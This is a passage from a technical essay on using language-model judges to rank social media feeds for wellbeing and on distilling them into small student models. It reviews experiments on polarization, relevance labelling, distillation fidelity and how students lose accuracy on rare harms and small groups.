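There is some evidence that such a judge tracks stated preferences better than engagement logs do. Penha and colleagues compared two podcast recommenders at Spotify. One scored better on the usual test on past listening, but the language-model judge rated the other higher, and 20 Spotify employees who tried both agreed with the judge. That is a very small and unusual sample, though.

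Interest is also a different target from wellbeing, so a judge told to predict interest will not account for wellbeing unless the prompt asks it to. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reorder YouTube's suggested videos based on people's real news histories. The new order suited users' tastes better, but it also showed more conspiratorial and extremist material to users who already had some in their histories. Extra instructions reduced that effect but also made the suggestions modestly less relevant.

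### Checking the judge against readers' own reports

Testing premise 1 requires a study in which a model predicts how a post will affect a reader and the reader then reports the actual effect. Few such studies exist, and those that do concern immediate reactions. Papers with "wellbeing prediction" in the title are often about the person who wrote the post. For instance, *Self-State Evidence Extraction and Well-Being Prediction from Social Media Timelines* estimates the mental state of Reddit users from what they post. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) found that a model identified writers' emotions better than individual readers did. A cheerful writer's post can still make a reader miserable, so a model that is good at identifying writers' emotions may not be good at predicting how posts affect readers.

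The closest check is in *Psychologically Potent, Computationally Invisible* (2026), for which Zhao, Gu and Gu asked 67 students in Hong Kong to browse Xiaohongshu, a Chinese lifestyle platform, for a week. Each day the students saved posts whose authors seemed better off than they were, posts whose authors seemed worse off, and posts that prompted no comparison. The result was 13,916 posts, split about equally among the three kinds and labelled with the reader's own reaction.

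GPT-5 guessed that reaction correctly for 52% of the test posts, where chance would give 33%. Its main error was labelling posts neutral when readers had felt a comparison. It labelled 60% of the posts neutral and identified only about four in ten of those that readers had not. A small Chinese language model trained on the students' labels got 68% right, about the same as two further readers from the same population, who matched the original labels 63% to 68% of the time. When asked again at least a day later, the same reader gave the same answer only about 82% of the time, so no model could have come close to 100%.

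The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5. Zhao and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, and stronger models have come out since. The small model had also trained on a random subset of the same study's posts, so it could pick up these students' habits. When the prompt listed which cues to look for, GPT-5's neutral answers fell to 33%, close to the true share. But its F1, averaged over the three labels, rose only from 0.52 to 0.55, while the small model scored 0.68.

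A student distilled from GPT-5's labels would have learned to call most of these posts harmless, whereas a small model trained on readers' reports did not. The source of the labels mattered more here than model size, so a platform that can collect such reports may do better to train on them directly than to copy a judge.

Even a correct answer about comparison would not show whether a post was good for the reader. In a follow-up with 29 people, Zhao and colleagues showed each participant AI-written posts of one kind. Posts about hardship produced the most unwanted emotions, more than posts about luckier people. The group is too small to prove much, but the result suggests that designers should not infer whether a post helps or harms readers from its type.

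Readers also differ from one another. In *Persona-E²*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected emotional responses to the same events from people whose personality traits they had measured. Language models struggled to predict how reactions varied with personality, especially for social media posts. Models asked to play a given personality tended to rely on stereotypes.

Two observational studies examine later outcomes. *Secondhand Stress* (2026) followed members of two online communities for graduate-school applicants. Those who engaged with distressed posts later expressed more anxiety, depression and stress than similar members who had not. *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (2026) found that expressions of distress rose sharply after people first used a news feed, then eased over the following weeks. In both studies, the outcome is also a model's estimate of how people felt, based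 on the language they used. Somebody who reads about stress may write about it more without feeling worse. And although the researchers compared similar users, people who seek out distressing posts may have been more likely to feel worse later anyway.

### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

Experiments avoid that last problem by assigning feeds at random. Piccardi and colleagues ran one on X in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 participants completed it. The same experiment showed that live scoring is fast enough for a working feed. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four. After three days of normal use, the researchers moved flagged posts far down one group's feed for a week and showed another group extra flagged posts. Each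 group had its own control group.

The effects on polarization were clear but modest. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party after the experiment, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

The wellbeing results depend on when the researchers asked. In short surveys inside the feed, seeing fewer flagged posts lowered anger by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, while seeing more raised anger by 5.1 and sadness by 4.4. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. In the survey after the experiment, which asked about emotions over the past week, none of the differences was significant. So the language model's labels picked out posts that made people feel worse at the time, even though its instructions were about democracy, not mood, but the effect was probably short-lived.

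*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested five rankers on 9,386 users of three platforms over six months around the 2024 US election. Every ranker had to respond within half a second. Challenging Stereotypes, a ranker that adds politically surprising posts, therefore used GPT-4o to score candidate posts in advance and a small classifier to decide live which posts to replace.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A negative number means an improvement in polarization but a decline in wellbeing or platform experience. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

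| Ranker | What scored the posts | Polarization | Wellbeing (WHO-5) | Platform experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Perspective classifiers | −0.015 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Perspective classifiers | −0.042* | 0.003 | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | GPT-4o in advance, small classifier live | −0.020 | 0.013 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | GPT-4o-mini and a small classifier | −0.011 | −0.013 | −0.010 |
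| Add News | Expert lists of news sources, small text-matching model | −0.044* | −0.016 | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.003 | −0.038* |

The polarization measure here combines warmth toward each party with comfort with having friends in it. The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, though that component alone was significant only at the 10% level. The experiment had no significant effect on empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

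None of the rankers changed wellbeing detectably. The pooled estimate has a standard error of 0.019, so the 95% range runs from about −0.04 to 0.03. That rules out a large effect of these rankers, but not a wellbeing gain as large as the improvement in polarization, which was only 0.027. An in-feed question about feeling angry, sad or disgusted also showed no effect, possibly because few people answered it.

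People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse, as measured by an index of questions about whether they had a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or saw something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* says this may be because the rankers had no round of user testing, or because more news about the other side is "just kind of a downer".

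The second row is encouraging for distillation. Its classifiers are built on a version of Google's PaLM 2 model that Jigsaw trained on human ratings of 11,973 comments, and they run fast enough to score posts as a page loads. They moved people's attitudes about as much as any ranker in the study. So a small model can have its intended effect on real people, at least when the intent is to reduce hostility. The experiment could not statistically separate the rankers from one another, so it doesn't show that small models beat large ones. These classifiers also did not learn from a language-model judge, so their success is not direct evidence of what copying one preserves.

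The classifiers also needed checking by hand. The team removed one for "nuance" because it had mostly learned to detect long comments, and dropped others that wrongly flagged constructive posts. Nobody had systematically validated the more expensive GPT-4o-mini scores for how much both parties would value a post.

None of the rankers in either experiment aimed to improve wellbeing, so the null results don't refute a wellbeing judge, which nobody has yet tested this way. Experiments support the idea that a model can spot content that upsets people in the moment. But there will be little evidence that ranking by a judge's scores makes people's lives go better until a platform tests this in an experiment, which would also serve as an audit of the judge.

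### Who decides what counts as wellbeing?

Some critics would reject the whole project because people disagree about what a good life is, and a company that ranks posts by its own idea of wellbeing makes that choice for millions of adults who never asked it to. This disagreement affects how to judge the Add News ranker, which made people less hostile to the other party but made their experience online worse. Readers could call that a success if they think citizens owe each other some attention to the news, or a failure if they think a feed should be pleasant. More data on the same outcomes would not settle the disagreement.

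A central definition can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point to platforms that treat minority users' posts as hate speech when those users repeat abuse they have received in order to call it out. According to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people differ in what they find harmful, and the same person can find a post bearable at one time and distressing at another.

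The usual reply is to let users choose. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave people a slider for each of the 19 values, running from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). Posts are ranked by the sum of their value scores, weighted by these settings, so the judge has to score each post only once for all users. People found it harder to recognise their choices in the feed when they adjusted several values at once. Kolluri and colleagues tested their own tool with 257 people and found that those with the full library of values could express what they wanted more precisely than those with a single framework.

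Sliders also reduce the judge's task from assessing what is good for a reader to detecting whether a post expresses a value such as caring or achievement. Agreement with annotators is reasonable evidence that the judge can do this. Users are left with the harder task of working out which values will do them good. Neither study measured whether people fared better with the feeds they had designed.

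Letting users choose also leaves the platform with decisions to make. It has to decide the default settings, which values get a slider, and what to do when a request looks dangerous. A person relapsing into an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more posts about fasting, and a feed that follows the request respects their choice while making them ill. A designer who wants an exception for such cases must again rely on somebody's judgment of what is good for the user, in a rare situation where a mistake does great harm.

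## What distillation preserves on ordinary content

*CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) is the closest public case to a distilled wellbeing judge. It lets people steer a recommender by typing what they want. Because the case is so close, it is a good first test of the second premise, that the student matches the judge on ordinary content.

### A film recommender that copies a language model

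The judge in CTRL-Rec is Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. It takes a description of a user, a request such as "I want something funny" and a film, and simulates whether the user would approve of the film. The researchers average the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, instead of using the single rating it would print. For example, 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 becomes 4.4. These averages serve as soft labels, which work best for distillation.

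Llama scored 220,000 pairings of a user's request with a film. At the invented price of $0.0001 per judgment, that would cost $22. Two embedding models then learned to reproduce the scores as a dot product:

v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

Here v is the judge's score for user u, film i and request r. The embedding models f and g are the two towers described earlier, with the request added on the user's side. Their product is one more weighted term in the ranking formula.

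The distilled version needs only one embedding computation for each new request, however many films there are. The researchers estimate from benchmarks on a single graphics card that, with 10 million films and 1,000 simultaneous requests, it would be at least 10⁸ times more efficient than running the language model on every pairing.

To find out how far requests can move a feed, the researchers took pairs of feeds and tried to turn one into the other. They first applied the best combination of genre and decade filters they could find. Then Gemini Flash 2.5, playing the user, compared the recommendations with the target feed and wrote a request, with up to three attempts. The best request cut the remaining distance between the feeds' average embeddings by up to about 45% when the feeds started far apart, and by about 30% when they started close. The number of films the feeds had in common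 showed a similar trend but was often zero.

The researchers also asked 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people log and rate films, to look for good recommendations for eight minutes with filters alone and eight minutes with filters and typed requests. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction 5.7 with requests and 4.9 without. They rated ease of control 5.4 with requests and 4.4 without, and their ability to express preferences 6.2 and 3.2. They marked about the same share of films as interesting in both conditions (16% and 14%). The request term had a weight of 0.995 in its trade-off with engagement, so participants probably saw mostly the student's choices.

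None of this measures whether the student agrees with Llama. An appendix section is headed "Computational Efficiency and Quality of Distillation", but it reports only efficiency results. Nineteen satisfied people are some evidence that the scores are useful, but they would probably have been just as satisfied with a student that disagreed with Llama about many films, as long as its suggestions were good.

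Films are also an easy case. The researchers acknowledge that the MovieLens dataset they used consists mainly of well-known titles that language models have probably read about in training. Most posts in a social feed, by contrast, are a few hours old, and nobody has written about them.

### What companies have measured

Companies have distilled language-model judgments into much larger systems, mostly to score relevance. Wang, Narayanan S and colleagues (2024) describe an early example in *Improving Pinterest Search Relevance Using Large Language Models*. Human raters sorted about 280,000 pairs of a search query and a Pin (a saved image or video) into five levels of relevance. The best language model the team trained on those labels, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, chose the right level for 60.2% of test pairs. For comparison, a single human rater is only about 70% accurate, and the team combined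 three raters' labels for each pair.

The student is a small network that takes precomputed embeddings and word-matching scores as input. It reached 48.4% when trained on the human labels alone and 54.8% with 30 million labels from the language model, which closes just over half the gap to 60.2%.

The student preserved coarse distinctions better than fine ones. The measure is how often a model ranks a random Pin from above a relevance cut-off higher than a random Pin from below it. With the cut-off at "marginally relevant", the student scored 0.908 and the Llama model 0.930. With the cut-off at the top level, "highly relevant", the student scored 0.850 and the Llama model 0.908.

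Apple's case is less direct. Christakopoulou, Velaga and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Search Relevance*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the judgments of the App Store's human raters. Its F1 against held-out human labels was 0.800, compared with 0.382 for a model ten times larger that was not fine-tuned. The team then added millions of the small model's labels to the training data for the App Store's search ranker, which also learns from clicks and downloads. The ranker's NDCG@3 hardly changed when measured against human relevance judgments, going from 0.803 to 0.805, and rose from 0.479 to 0.484 when measured against clicks and downloads. In a worldwide test, the share of searches that led to a download rose by 0.24%, with the largest gains on rare queries, for which Apple has little data on user behaviour.

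YouTube's case is the closest to wellbeing, because the labels describe the "vibe" of a short video, such as authentic, inspiring or calming. In *LLM-Powered Nuanced Video Attribute Annotation for Enhanced Recommendations* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in-house experts first agreed on definitions and labelled a reference set. For one attribute, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 81.3% against that set, compared with 63.2% for outside crowd workers. The experts also used Gemini's mistakes to refine their definitions. For example, an early definition of "authentic" could wrongly exclude heavily edited video diaries, so they told the model to give more weight to how genuine the creator seemed. This is a sensible way to get closer to the intent, but it gave Gemini an advantage over the crowd workers.

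Gemini labels between 100,000 and a million videos a day, and small student models extend the labels to the whole collection, processing tens of millions a day. Long and colleagues say this involves "only minor quality loss" and that students must pass a fidelity check, but they give no figure for either. In experiments on live traffic, labels for one attribute raised "satisfied consumption" by 0.21%. That gain may have come from Gemini's labels rather than a student's, because the team usually tests Gemini's labels first and distils only after they have proved useful.

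LinkedIn's search judge is the only system discussed here with published figures for the student's agreement with both the judge and human experts. Le and colleagues still made agreement with the experts their main criterion for success, with a target kappa of at least 0.7.

| System | Judge vs humans | Student vs judge | Student vs humans | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest search | 60.2% accuracy | No figure | 54.8% accuracy | Successful searches +0.7% in the US, +2.0% elsewhere |
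| App Store search | F1 0.800 | No figure | NDCG@3 0.805, up from 0.803 | Searches leading to a download +0.24% |
| YouTube short videos | F1 81.3% | "Only minor quality loss" | No figure | Satisfied consumption +0.21% |
| LinkedIn people search | Kappa 0.77 | Kappa 0.81 | Kappa 0.73 | Daily active users +0.25% |

The second premise concerns the "student vs judge" column, which has the fewest entries. The live results can't fill it, because people may act on search results for many reasons besides relevance. At Pinterest, for example, successful searches rose more outside the US than inside it, but human raters saw a smaller improvement in relevance in Germany and France than in the US.

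Relevance is also easier to judge than wellbeing. In *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (2026), a language-model judge agreed with human relevance labels 92.6% of the time, for a kappa of 0.84. GPT-5 correctly guessed only 52% of Hong Kong students' reactions to posts. A judge can mostly tell whether a Pin matches the query "blue kitchen tiles" from the Pin and the query alone, and a small model can learn much of this from matching words. So results from these systems probably overstate how well a student model would copy a judge of wellbeing.

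### Similar accuracy, different answers

The missing column, how often the student agrees with the judge, can't be calculated from Pinterest's accuracy figures. The judge is right on 60.2% of pairs and the student on 54.8%, which is compatible with any agreement rate from 15% to 94.6%. Agreement is lowest if their correct answers overlap as little as possible, and highest if the student is right only where the judge is and repeats all of the judge's mistakes.

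A small public example shows such a difference. Kalyan Dutia of Climate Policy Radar, which runs search tools for climate documents, had GPT-5 label 5,500 passages by whether they describe a flow of finance, then trained a far smaller student model on the labels. The student's F1 on a test set was 0.828 and GPT-5's was 0.846, so Dutia describes the student as matching GPT-5. But for every 100 passages that describe a flow of finance, GPT-5 finds 79 and wrongly flags about 8 others, while the student finds 87 and wrongly flags about 23.

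This may be an acceptable trade-off for a search tool, and Dutia could change it by moving the student's cut-off. It would matter more in a feed. If the label were "likely to upset this reader", a platform that switched from the judge to the student would hide many more harmless posts, even though the F1 would hardly change. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues for this reason that a retained score should not be the default evidence that distillation worked.

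### An experiment in copying

The distinction between accuracy and fidelity owes much to Stanton and colleagues, who in 2021 set out to make students copy their teachers as closely as possible. Distillation usually minimises a mixture of two losses:

L = α · L_labels + (1 − α) · L_teacher

The first term compares the student's answers with the true labels and the second compares them with the teacher's. Stanton and colleagues set α to 0 in their main experiments, so the student learned only from the teacher. The second term is

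L_teacher = −τ² Σⱼ σⱼ(z_t/τ) · log σⱼ(z_s/τ)

where z_t and z_s are the raw scores that teacher and student give to each possible answer j, and σ turns raw scores into probabilities. The temperature τ controls how much the student sees of the teacher's doubts. Suppose a teacher gives three answers raw scores of 6, 3 and 0. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%, so the student learns little except which answer came first. At τ = 4 they are 59%, 28% and 13%, and the student also learns that the second answer was more plausible than the third.

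Copying worked on an easy task. The team trained a small teacher network on only 200 examples of handwritten digits, and it misread about one image in seven. They then trained an identical student network on the teacher's answers for up to several hundred thousand images. The student gave the same answer as the teacher on over 99% of new images, including ones the teacher got wrong.

Distillation worked much less well on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. The teacher and student again had the same design, so the student could have matched the teacher exactly. Adding artificial images to the training data raised their agreement, but it stayed below 80%. The student was more accurate than its teacher at first, but lost some of that advantage as their agreement rose.

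The gap also appeared with larger photographs and with text. Where the table lists "five networks" as the teacher, the student learned from the average of their answers.

| Task | Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDB) | One network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| | Five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| What does a photo show? (ImageNet) | One network | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
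| | Five networks | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many individual verdicts change, as the film reviews show. With a single teacher, the student and teacher disagreed on 13.5% of reviews, although their accuracy differed by only one point. Each review is either positive or negative, so exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The student therefore corrected the teacher on about 7.3% of reviews and introduced new errors on about 6.3%.

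Even the agreement figures somewhat overstate how well distillation works, because two good models agree on many items simply by both being right. Stanton and colleagues note that a model with 95% accuracy must agree with one of 75% accuracy on at least 70% of items, even if neither has learned from the other. To allow for this, they also trained students on an independent teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Much of the agreement between a student and its teacher can therefore come from both learning the same task. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly measures how closely both the distilled student and other comparison models match the teacher.

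### Why the copies fall short

Student size explains little of the failure to copy the teacher. Students with the same design as their teachers also failed, and doubling the student's depth raised agreement with the teacher by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

Perhaps the student had not seen enough of the right examples to learn what the teacher would do on other images. Stanton and colleagues tried rotating, recolouring and blending the training images, and reached at best 86% agreement with a teacher of five networks. Raising the temperature to 4 without changing the images gave 84.5%. Adding random noise or unrelated pictures lowered agreement. Fresh images that the teacher had never trained on helped slightly, but agreement peaked at around 85%.

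The main cause was the training process, which failed to make the student match the teacher even on the training examples. In one test with a smaller network, agreement on the training images was 79% after the usual 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. A perfect solution existed, because the student could have the same internal settings as the teacher. The researchers therefore started students at various points between random settings and the teacher's. Those that started a quarter of the way or less toward the teacher got stuck in a poor solution, while those that started at least three-eighths of the way reached almost 100% agreement.

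That trick requires a student built like its teacher, so a platform with a huge judge and a tiny student can't use it. Collecting more varied examples gives a better picture of the teacher's general behavior, but the student has a harder time fitting them. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that larger teachers do not always produce better students, so using a larger judge may not help either.

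These experiments used modest networks trained from scratch. Students today are often language models already pretrained on a large amount of text, which should help. LinkedIn's kappa of 0.81 shows that close copying is possible in a working system. A wellbeing student also only has to produce a single score rather than choose among 100 categories. But the film-review student only had to answer yes or no, and it still disagreed with a single teacher on more than an eighth of the reviews.

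### How much the amount of data matters

Stanton and colleagues found that better copies of the teacher were not reliably more accurate, but Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* that fidelity can still matter. They trained pairs of identical students on the same examples, one from the true labels and the other from a teacher's soft answers, and varied how much of the teacher's training data the students received.

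Distillation helped most when data was scarce. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 images, the student trained on labels reached 35% accuracy and the distilled student reached 61%. With all the images, they reached 74% and 77%. Softening every label by the same amount added only about half a point, so most of the benefit came from the image-specific uncertainty in the teacher's predictions. Replacing those predictions with hard labels consistently reduced the gains.

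Across the different amounts of data, the students that gained the most accuracy also matched their teacher most closely, though none matched it completely. So fidelity seems to matter when the teacher has learned much more than the student could from its own examples.

A wellbeing student usually learns from a judge's scores, because they are cheap and readers' own reports are scarce. Distillation has an advantage only while true labels are scarce. Across five of six small datasets, distilled students did better on average than students trained on true labels. On the sixth and largest, which contains photographs of food, students trained on 75,750 true labels were 82% accurate and distilled students 75%. The Xiaohongshu study, where a small model trained on readers' reports beat GPT-5, also suggests that true labels work better when there are enough of them.

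Most of these results come from images. Distilled students developed internal representations of images much like their teachers', but their representations of text were often less like their teachers' than those of students trained on ordinary labels. Lanzillotta and colleagues suspect that distillation may work differently for language, which would make the image results a weaker guide to feeds of written posts.

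### When a student beats its judge

In the table of film reviews and photos, students were slightly more accurate than a single teacher. One explanation is that they average out its random errors, as the student in the chess-labelling project did. Suppose that a group of posts look alike to the student, and the judge's score for each one is

p = s + b + e

where s is the true value, b is a mistake that the judge makes on the whole group, and e is random error with variance σ². The true values also vary within the group, with variance v. Given enough examples, the student learns the group's average score, which still contains b but almost none of e. The average squared errors are then

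judge: b² + σ²

student: b² + v

The student is more accurate than the judge if v is smaller than σ², that is, if the judge's noise is larger than the real differences between the posts. If b = 0.1 and the typical random error is 0.2, the judge's typical error is 0.22. If the posts' true values typically differ from their average by 0.1, the student's typical error is 0.14. If they differ by 0.3, it is 0.32, and the student is worse than the judge because it averages away real differences. In both cases, the student's error includes all of the shared mistake b.

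The results with five networks fit this explanation. Averaging five teachers' answers already removes some of the noise, and their students were about a point *less* accurate than the teachers. A platform could have the judge score each training post several times and use the average, to get some of the same benefit without relying on the student to ignore the right differences between posts.

Some students outperform their teachers by far more. On one of Lanzillotta and colleagues' small datasets, a teacher that identified the car model in 55% of new images produced students that identified it in 74%. The researchers had adjusted only the teacher's last layer to the new task. The teacher had also been trained on the same images as the students, with their true labels, so its answers on those images may have been much more accurate than 55%. A language model that scores posts from written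 instructions has no such advantage on the training posts, so we should not expect a wellbeing student to improve on its teacher by a similar amount.

A student that outperforms its judge is good for a wellbeing feed if the judge is inconsistent about posts that affect people in much the same way, but bad if the student has lost distinctions that matter to readers. Readers' own reports would show which case applies, and repeated scores from the judge would at least show how inconsistent it is.

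### What the disagreements cost a feed

A disagreement rate of 10% or 15% may still do little harm to a feed of ordinary posts. Suppose the judge's and the student's scores follow a bivariate normal distribution (a joint bell curve) with a correlation of 0.9, and each picks its top 10 posts out of 500. The two selections will usually share only about six posts. But when both are measured by the judge's scores, the student's picks will have, on average, 90% of the advantage over randomly chosen posts that the judge's picks have. In general, a correlation of r preserves a share r of that advantage. Most of the swaps, like the shuffling student's in the earlier example, are between posts that the judge scored almost equally.

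By this estimate, the second premise is plausible if "matches" means a small loss in the judge's score on the posts people see, which is what matters most for a feed, but much less plausible if it means giving the same verdict on each post. For wellbeing in particular, the premise is still a guess, because CTRL-Rec, the nearest case, has no agreement figure and the best figures come from job and people search. Using a bell curve also assumes that the student's errors are spread evenly across kinds of post.

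## Rare harms, small groups and unfamiliar content

A student's errors often cluster, and a rare kind of post can account for most of them without noticeably changing the overall figures. Suppose the judge scores 1,000,000 posts and marks 1,000 as seriously harmful. The student misses 600 of these and wrongly flags 999 others.

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Student flags the post | 400 | 999 |
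| Student does not flag it | 600 | 998,001 |

The student and the judge agree on 99.84% of posts and disagree on 1,599. Yet the student catches only 40% of the posts the judge labels harmful, and only 29% of the student's flags match the judge's label. A program that never flagged anything would agree with the judge more often, on 99.90% of posts. Cohen's kappa is only 0.33, which does indicate a problem, but only when it is calculated for this label alone.

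### How training produces the misses

Training minimises the average loss over all posts, and only one post in a thousand is harmful. A change to the student might raise its score on every harmful post from 0.20 to 0.54, enough to flag them all at a cut-off of 0.5. But if the same change raised the score on every other post from 0.010 to 0.011, the average loss would go up, so training would not make the change.

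Rare content also gives the student few examples to learn from. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 harmful posts are open threats, and the other 600 belong to thirty less obvious kinds with 20 posts each. A random training sample of 100,000 posts will contain about 40 threats but an average of only two posts from each of the other kinds, and about four of the thirty kinds will be missing. A student that learned to recognise only threats would miss all 600 of the other harmful posts.

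Finally, a small model can make fewer distinctions. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, uses the term "capacity gap" for cases where the student has too few parameters to fit the data as accurately as its teacher. Suppose the student cannot tell the 600 missed posts from 2,400 harmless posts that resemble them. It might, for example, confuse praise for a dangerous fast with an account of a religious one. The best single score it can give all 3,000 posts is then 0.2, the share that is harmful, and it flags none of them.

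These causes probably reinforce one another. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) argue that rare or context-dependent behaviour gets less supervision, and that a student model with limited capacity then favours whatever dominates the training data. They did not test this explanation separately.

The usual first remedy is *oversampling*, which means showing the student each rare example several times. If engineers repeat every harmful post k times, a student that would have given a group of posts the score p learns to give it

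p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With k = 10, a score of 0.2 becomes 0.71. The student now flags all 3,000 look-alikes, so it catches the 600 harmful posts and wrongly flags another 2,400. Agreement with the judge falls only from 99.84% to 99.66%, but that small drop understates the effect on the people who wrote the 2,400 posts. Lowering the cut-off to 0.15 would have caught the same posts without retraining. Oversampling does more if the student has spare capacity and had not learned the distinction. But copying two posts ten times adds no new information about harmful posts, and it does not supply examples of the four missing kinds.

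New examples are more useful than copies of existing ones, and the posts on which the student and the judge disagree are a good place to find them. In the invented example, 600 of the 1,599 disagreements are missed harms, while a random sample of 1,599 posts would probably contain only one. People can check that many posts in a few days.

Some methods use disagreement in the opposite way. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) trains a small model on labels from several language models. When the small model disagrees with a label, the method treats the label as suspect and changes its weight in training. The researchers found that disagreement was effective at identifying the language models' mistakes. That makes sense for common content, which the small model handles well. For rare harms it could backfire, because the method would give less weight to the 600 posts the small model most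 needs to learn from.

### Which categories and groups lose

Researchers first documented uneven losses in image recognition. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting connections. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning. Deleting 90% of the connections lowered average accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories from 76.7% to 72.6%, but 637 categories did significantly better or worse than expected from the overall drop. The losses among these categories were larger than the gains.

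The researchers then asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images, some of which the pruned networks labelled differently from the original networks. About 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the rest, which fits the worry about subtle harms. But 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so some of the apparent damage involved images with no clear right answer.

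In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) directly tested distillation, a different procedure, by comparing distilled students with identical models trained only on the true labels. To make the "unbalanced" datasets, the researchers removed images until the most common category had 100 times as many as the rarest. The last row is for a different kind of model, which predicted people's incomes from census data.

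| Data | Change in average accuracy (points) | Change for the worst-off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +0.42 | Ten worst categories: −2.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.93 | Worst category: +3.33 |
| CIFAR-100, unbalanced | +2.17 | Worst category: −1.46 |
| CIFAR-10, unbalanced | +1.92 | Worst category: +4.40 |
| Income (UCI Adult) | +3.10 | Asian men: −5.94; Black women: −2.38 |

Rarity alone does not explain this pattern, since the worst category in the unbalanced CIFAR-10 gained more than the average did. Model size does not explain it either, because the ImageNet result in the table comes from a student as large as its teacher. In the unbalanced CIFAR-100 models, Lukasik and colleagues found that the teacher often gave wrong answers with high confidence on the hardest categories, and the student reproduced that confidence.

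Their remedy, AdaAlpha, trusts the teacher less where it does badly. For each category y, the loss is

L = (1 − a_y) · L_labels + a_y · L_teacher

The weight a_y is the teacher's average probability for the right category minus its average probability for a wrong one, or zero if the difference is negative. On the unbalanced CIFAR-100, the method raised accuracy in the ten worst categories from 0.9% with ordinary distillation to 4.2%, and average accuracy from 45.4% to 48.6%. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy in the worst ten from 22.0% to 23.2%, still slightly below the 23.6% of a model trained without a teacher. On CIFAR-10, it lowered average accuracy by 0.2 points. It did not improve accuracy in the 100 worst categories of an unbalanced ImageNet, which stayed at about 1%.

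A second method, which penalised mistakes on hard categories more heavily, did well on the unbalanced CIFAR-10 but broke down during training on the two harder unbalanced datasets. The researchers suspect that they had too few examples per category to set the penalties. If so, reweighting by group lacks data for the groups that need it most. Weighting individual examples is also hard, because *When Does Knowledge Distillation Hurt?* (2026), a study of summaries in Bangla, found that simple rules are poor predictors of which examples distillation will help.

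AdaAlpha also falls back on true labels when the teacher is unreliable. A platform that has only the judge's scores has no such labels, so it would need readers' own reports, at least for the groups where it doubts the judge.

### The evidence from text classifiers

Results for harmful language are more mixed than the image studies suggest. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, distilled a BERT language model into the smaller DistilBERT to identify toxic posts from Twitter and Gab. Each gap in the table is the largest difference between groups, in percentage points, in either the share of toxic posts caught or the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged, whichever difference is larger.

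| Model | Accuracy | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75.8% | 1.13 | 1.63 |
| Small model, true labels only | 73.3% | 6.41 | 4.79 |
| Distilled, temperature 1 | 73.6% | 6.18 | 4.35 |
| Distilled, temperature 9 | 73.7% | 2.99 | 1.28 |

The small models' accuracies are all within half a point of one another, but their racial gaps vary by a factor of two. Raising the temperature, which passes more of the teacher's uncertainty to the student, reduced both gaps with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy peaked at 74.6%, at a temperature of 7. Even so, the smallest racial gap is more than double the teacher's. A platform can also adjust the temperature only if its judge outputs probabilities, not just labels.

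On these posts, distilling a small model was a better choice than training one from scratch, but there was reason to worry about replacing the teacher with it. Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from mixing up two comparisons, one between the distilled model and a small model trained from scratch, and the other between the distilled model and its teacher.

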